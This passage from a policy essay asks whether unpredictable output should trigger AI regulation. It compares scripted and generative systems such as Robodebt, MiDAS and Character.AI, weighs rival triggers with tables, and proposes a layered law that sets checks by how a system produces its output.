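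The allegations also concern two dangers, emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. Scripting would do much more to prevent encouragement of self-harm than to prevent dependence, since a companion like the hypothetical Robin could still foster dependence with stored messages.

### What would a fair comparison need?

Comparing scripted and generative systems by number of victims or by their worst allegations doesn't isolate the effect of scripting. Scripted systems look much worse by number of victims, since no chatbot lawsuit has 433,000, but generative chatbots look much worse by the second measure because they have been accused of contributing to a death and the bank's card menu has not.

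One problem is that the available figures account for exposure differently, or not at all. The 85% in Michigan is a share of the computer-only fraud findings that the agency reviewed, not of everyone whose records MiDAS examined. A chatbot's error rate is usually a share of its answers to test questions. The number of lawsuits can't be converted to a rate without knowing how many people used the product and for how long. A popular chatbot could have more lawsuits than an obscure one and still be safer per conversation.

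The systems also had different powers. Robodebt could lead to money being taken from a person's tax refund or bank account even if they had never replied to a letter. A chatbot that only talks can't do that, though it can persuade someone to act. A language model with authority to issue debt notices might be worse than Robodebt. Robodebt's averaging formula would have been harmless if used only as a classroom exercise.

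Some failures are also more likely to be reported than others. Robodebt sent letters that people could show to lawyers, journalists and tribunals, and the government held central records that public inquiries could demand. Harmful conversations with a generative chatbot may stay on a private phone unless the user or a relative discloses them. Scripted chatbots probably have unreported failures as well, such as when a customer reports fraud, receives a scripted answer about delivery times and gives up.

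A randomised trial avoids most of these problems by giving the two kinds of chatbot to similar groups of people for the same purpose. The trial of Woebot's scripted and generative versions did this, but with roughly 160 users it was far too small to compare rare harms.

The necessary size is easy to estimate. Suppose one version seriously harms 1 user in 1,000 and the other harms 2 in 1,000. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

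$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.001 \times 0.999 + 0.002 \times 0.998)}{(0.002 - 0.001)^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

or 47,000 people in all, nearly 300 times as many as in the Woebot trial. A company that already serves millions of users could reach that number, but it would have to offer both versions, follow up the people who stopped using them, and count harms in the same way for each. For a mental health product, it would also need people ready to step in, and their interventions would prevent some of the harm that the trial was trying to measure.

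## Should unpredictable output decide which systems are regulated?

Unpredictable output works poorly as the only test of which systems a law covers. It misses harmful software that follows fixed rules and includes a lot of harmless generative software. It is more useful for deciding how a company should check a system that the law covers for another reason. No trial has been large enough to show whether scripted or generative systems do more harm, so legislators have to rely largely on argument to choose which property of a system justifies imposing duties.

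For deciding which systems to regulate, the most useful definition of "unpredictable" output is output that nobody approved in advance and nobody could have worked out from a known rule. Without the second condition, the test would cover every pocket calculator, since nobody approves a calculator's answers in advance.

### The case for the trigger

The argument starts from the fact that an employee can read all 27 of the bank's stored replies before any customer sees them, while a tester can only sample what a language model might write. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluators of single-task software know what it should do and which inputs to expect, and can repeat each other's tests. A general-purpose model has no single task, and companies that adapt it can change how it behaves, so tests of the original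 model may reveal little about a particular product built on it.

Companies may also escape blame for output they didn't foresee. Ryan Calo, an American law professor, examined this problem for robots in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), where he calls useful but unpredictable behaviour "emergence". Suppose an owner tells a robot to deliver a package, and it badly injures someone by doing so in an unexpected way. A criminal court would ask what the owner intended or knew, and a civil court what the owner should have foreseen. If the manufacturer made the robot "unpredictable by design", the answer to both questions may be "nothing", which leaves the victim with nobody to hold responsible.

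Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives a medical example of output that surprised experts. Pathologists suspected that studying the tissue around a breast tumour alongside the tumour itself might help to predict a patient's outlook. Analysis by a program called C-Path showed that the surrounding tissue was the better predictor. Scherer warns that a court might treat what a system learns after release as a "superseding cause", an intervening event that frees the designer from liability, which could leave the victim without compensation. Scherer also points out that the designers of such systems want unexpected solutions, so they intend unforeseeable behaviour in general even if they don't foresee a specific act.

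This part of the argument is weaker for chatbots. The bank's language model finished learning before its release, so the bank couldn't blame anything the model learned later. Courts can also deal with the problem directly, as the tribunal did in the Air Canada case. A rule that companies are responsible for whatever their software writes would protect customers regardless of how the software is designed.

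Users also get less warning when a generated reply is wrong. A customer who reports fraud and receives a stored paragraph about delivery times can see that it doesn't fit, but a language model's false promise about a late card fits the question. That is a good reason to tell customers that a machine wrote the reply. But fixed rules can also produce errors that are just as hard to notice. A Robodebt letter contained a plausible figure too, and the recipient might have needed six-year-old payslips to show that it was wrong.

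Finally, the trigger exempts simple tools from regulation. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems. If a menu of opening hours were regulated, a clinic would probably remove it rather than pay even a small part of that.

### What the trigger misses and what it includes

The most serious objection to this test is the harm that fixed rules did in Australia and Michigan. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a paper on public registers of the algorithms that German authorities use, describes a related concern. If the AI Act's definition excludes rule-based automation, a register that adopts that definition will omit deterministic scoring and eligibility systems. Citizens could then look up a ministry's chatbot but not the formula that set their benefits.

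A defender of the trigger could reply that other laws already deal with unlawful debts. That is reasonable for a law about companion chatbots, which has no need to mention welfare, but less convincing for a general AI law that aims to protect people's rights. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though the debts it calculated by averaging income had no legal basis.

The trigger also covers harmless generative software, such as an app that writes birthday poems. This broad coverage is easier to defend when the app's maker only has to add a notice than under the GUARD Act, which has fines of up to $250,000.

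The word "unpredictable" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to variation, authorship or the limits of testing. Two of Calo's examples of emergence are quite simple programs. One was television host Stephen Colbert's Twitter account that automatically put the names of Fox News personalities into film reviews. One post implied that a presenter had taken communion while drunk, which could have been defamatory if a person had written it. The other was an artist's bot that bought random items on Amazon. Neither program needed to learn from data to produce results that nobody had chosen. Calo also cites a warning that nobody can test even ordinary software completely.

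Legislators can largely solve this problem by writing one meaning into the law. They could ask, for example, whether a person approved each reply before any member of the public could receive it.

### Thin scripts

A company may also redesign or relabel a product to escape the law. Yew and colleagues describe "reverse AI washing", in which a company wraps an AI system in rule-based software and argues that the result isn't AI. In one of their examples, AI generates data in advance and an ordinary keyword search retrieves it. A company might also add a "human veneer", an employee who nominally makes each decision but usually follows the software's advice.

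The AI Act may be especially vulnerable to companies disputing whether their systems count as AI. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) cites a commentary that treats inference as the only characteristic separating AI systems from classical software. A company that successfully argues that its system does not infer escapes the whole Act.

Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act by mid-2025, so they rely on precedents from other industries. When the European Union regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals to cause mutations, producing similar crops that the rules didn't cover. Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck, a category with easier environmental requirements. Because imported light trucks were taxed, it imported the vehicles as passenger cars and then removed the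 rear seats to make them trucks again.

Some scripts around a language model do reduce risk, though. A clinic removes a real risk if a nurse corrects every reply the model drafts. If the model instead rewrites the script overnight and nobody reads it, the risk remains, because the replies are still unchecked even though they were written earlier. A law can distinguish these cases based on whether a person approved the replies.

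Companies could use the same tactic with other triggers. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed laws that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. That might let the company argue that its software only contributes to the decision.

### Silent updates

An update can bring a product under the law without its operator noticing. If unpredictable output had triggered regulation, the charity that ran the Tessa chatbot would have taken on legal duties the day the chatbot was upgraded, and the charity says nobody told it about the upgrade.

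It can also be unclear who is responsible for a change. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 policy and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, and found no clear, consistent boundary between an AI model and the system around it. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, a vendor that loosens a chatbot's output filter changes the system but not the model, while a supplier that retrains the model changes both.

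The AI Act deals with part of the problem. Wang and colleagues explain that an organisation can take on the legal role of provider if it substantially modifies a system it deploys or changes the system's purpose. This rule wouldn't have helped the charity that offered Tessa, which says it changed nothing. A duty on vendors to tell their clients before adding a generative feature would suit this case better.

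Other triggers can also change a product's status, such as a company starting to advertise a stress app as a treatment for anxiety. But the company's own managers make that decision, so they are very unlikely to miss it.

### What makes a good legal definition?

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for a legal definition, drawn from European and American legal principles and from good legislative practice. A definition should not include cases that need no regulation or leave out cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

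Schuett concludes that existing definitions of AI are far too broad and vague, and suggests that legislators instead define the sources of risk, which are a system's technical approach, application and capabilities. The first three columns below give Schuett's assessment of each source, and the last assesses unpredictable output against the same requirements.

| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability | Unpredictable output |
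|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out harmless cases | No | Yes, in many cases | No | No |
| Includes all risky cases | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the law fixes one meaning |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes | For the company, but often not for outsiders |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes | Yes, if the law names no technique |

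Unpredictable output works about as well as a capability would as a trigger for regulation, but it is harder for outsiders to assess. For example, nobody outside Air Canada could tell from its chatbot's answer about bereavement fares whether the chatbot had written the answer or selected it. No trigger in the table meets every requirement, so a law that relies on only one will misclassify some systems, whichever it uses.

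In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI. Their main advice is to "regulate verbs, not nouns", meaning behaviour instead of things. Where a law must tell robots from other entities, they want courts to decide case by case using six functional criteria. If a definition is unavoidable, they want regulators to write it and to treat it as temporary.

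They criticise California's 2018 bot law for defining "bot" so broadly that a person with a phone might count as one. But the law prohibits only certain kinds of deception, so an honest phone owner is unlikely to break it. This supports their advice, because a badly defined term does less harm when the law prohibits a narrow range of behaviour.

Case-by-case decisions work less well for duties that a company must perform before anyone complains. The maker of a companion app has to know at launch, before any court has ruled, whether it needs a suicide protocol. Colorado's draft rules are closer to what Casey and Lemley recommend for such cases, because a regulator wrote them and can revise them more easily than legislators could.

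### Rival triggers

Wang and colleagues prefer rules based on use and consequences, because the same model can screen job applicants, draft legal documents or write children's stories, and each use raises different concerns. A test based on intended use also covers software that follows fixed rules. Its main weakness is that companies have some control over what they say a product is for. A general assistant may have no stated purpose, and a wellness app can avoid the word "treatment".

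A trigger based on *effect on rights* covers systems whose decisions change someone's legal position or have a similarly significant effect. Schuett compares a virtual assistant that reminds its user of friends' birthdays with one that can buy products. European data protection law already uses this test, so courts and companies have some experience with it. The test doesn't cover software that does harm only by persuading or misinforming people.

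The *relationship* trigger, which many of the companion chatbot laws use, addresses one kind of persuasion. Calo describes experiments in which people attributed social roles to shapes moving on a page, and a soldier in Iraq who ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Attachment doesn't require generated conversation, so this trigger could sensibly cover Robin, the companion app with 5,000 stored messages, but it wouldn't protect someone who is wrongly told they owe a debt.

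The *number of users* is a rough measure of how far a mistake can spread, which mattered in Robodebt. But a company learns this number only after release, and a chatbot used by 200 patients can still give one of them fatal advice.

*Autonomy* matters most for agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the risk agents pose depends on engineering decisions about which tools they can use, which data they can reach and how they move between steps. Two programs may use the same model to write the same payment order, but if only one can also send it, only that one can empty an account. A law could exempt software whose outputs a person approves, but that person may approve every output without checking it.

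Regulating systems by *model capability* suits dangers that aren't tied to a particular use. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) examines the case for regulating AI as a technology and not only in its applications. Legislators often measure training compute instead of capability because it is easy to verify. Wang and colleagues object that a compute threshold can include a harmless climate model and miss a misinformation bot that needs little compute.

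Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers of this kind only as a last resort, when three conditions hold:

- A rule that ignores the technology would be impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Unpredictable output fails the first condition for most of the chatbots in this comparison, because legislators can regulate therapy, debt collection or companionship directly. It might meet that condition for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a weapon, because regulators who waited for a harmful use would act too late.

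### Eight systems, seven triggers

A small test shows how much the choice of trigger matters. Harm counts as documented here if a court, tribunal, public inquiry or government agency has accepted that the system cost real people money or health. The triggers need equally definite meanings:

- Unpredictable output: the system composes new text that nobody approved.
- Intended use: the system is for health, public benefits or legal work.
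- Effect on rights: its output itself creates a debt, a penalty or an entitlement.
- Relationship: its maker designed it for a continuing social or emotional relationship.
- Number of users: it has dealt with more than 10,000 people.
- Autonomy: nobody checks an output before it takes effect.
- Capability: it runs on a general-purpose language model.

A question mark means that the answer is unknown or debatable.

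| System | Documented harm | Unpredictable | Use | Rights | Relationship | Users | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| MiDAS | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Yes | ? | No | No | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| Tessa, after its upgrade | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | ? |
| Character.AI | Alleged | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
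| Woebot, scripted version | No | No | Yes | No | ? | ? | Yes | No |
| Therabot | No | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lexis+ AI | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | No | Yes |
| **Harmful systems covered, of 3** | | 0–1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2–3 | 3 | 0–1 |
| **Other systems included, of 5** | | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 4 | 3–4 |

Unpredictable output is a poor test for deciding which systems to regulate. It covers at most one of the three systems with documented harm, but four of the other five. Autonomy covers all three, but also nearly all the others. Effect on rights has the fewest errors, missing only Air Canada's chatbot. Adding retail sales to the list of sensitive uses would cover that chatbot, but also every online shop's.

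How the tests rank depends heavily on what counts as harm. If the allegations against Character.AI are true, the unpredictable-output test covers one or two of four harmful systems, the relationship trigger covers one, and the effect-on-rights test covers two.

The eight systems were hand-picked, so they illustrate how the triggers differ without proving which is best. Two of the three harmful systems demanded money for a government, which favours the trigger based on rights. Choosing more companion chatbots would have favoured the relationship trigger. Regulating a system without documented harm isn't necessarily a mistake. Staff corrected 13 of Therabot's replies during its trial, and a law requiring such supervision might prevent harm that would otherwise have placed Therabot among the harmful systems.

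### Purpose first, then checks

Legislators can also combine triggers. Schuett gives the example of a law that applies only to facial recognition used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). This makes the law more precise, but it doesn't cover a system that lacks any one of these elements, so a police force could avoid it by switching to another technique.

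A layered design avoids this by applying the law according to a system's purpose, then setting the checks the company must carry out according to how the system produces its output. Grieman and Early (2023) made an early proposal in this direction, with risk categories based on a system's inputs and outputs, and on how well people can explain its decisions.

Suppose a law covered all software that gives the public health advice or tells people what they owe. The checks might be:

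| How the system produces its output | Before release | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Stored replies | A qualified person reads every reply | Staff correct a bad reply once, for everyone |
| Fixed formula | Staff confirm that the rule is lawful and compare its results with real records | People can see the calculation and challenge it |
| Classifier choosing approved replies | Staff read every reply and measure wrong matches, including for messages that fit none | Staff sample conversations for wrong matches |
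| Language model writing replies | Testers try a large sample of messages, including some from people in distress | The company keeps records, monitors conversations and retests after each model update |

This law would have covered Robodebt, even though its formula was simple. Checking it against a few hundred people's payslips would very probably have exposed the averaging error, but only if officials had reported the results honestly.

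Clinics would also have much less reason to put a scripted menu in front of a language model to avoid regulation. The law would still apply, and the system would qualify for the lighter checks only if someone had read every reply. Tessa would have been covered even before its upgrade, because it was always meant for people at risk of eating disorders. The upgrade would have added the checks for generated text, but the charity would have been certain to learn of the change only if the vendor had been required to report it.

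Scherer's certification proposal could give companies a reason to cooperate. An agency would certify AI systems as safe, and the makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability. Makers and operators of uncertified systems would be strictly liable, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. In a layered law, the agency could base certification on the checks for each design.

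Parts of this approach already exist. The FDA decides coverage by intended use and is considering separate tests for generative devices. The AI Act comes close, but its rules for sensitive uses don't cover a fixed formula like Robodebt's, because such a formula isn't an AI system. American bank regulators have done nearly the opposite of layering by excluding generative AI from their model guidance before providing other checks for it.

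The hardest case for a layered law is the general assistant. A person can ask ChatGPT about antidepressants, a tax debt and a divorce, even if its developer never advertised it for any of these. A law limited to advertised purposes would exclude all three conversations, but a law that included every possible purpose would cover every assistant for everything. A workable compromise might be to cover any use that the company knows is common, such as health questions that appear regularly in its records. The company would then have to test the assistant's answers to those questions, even if its terms of service prohibited them.
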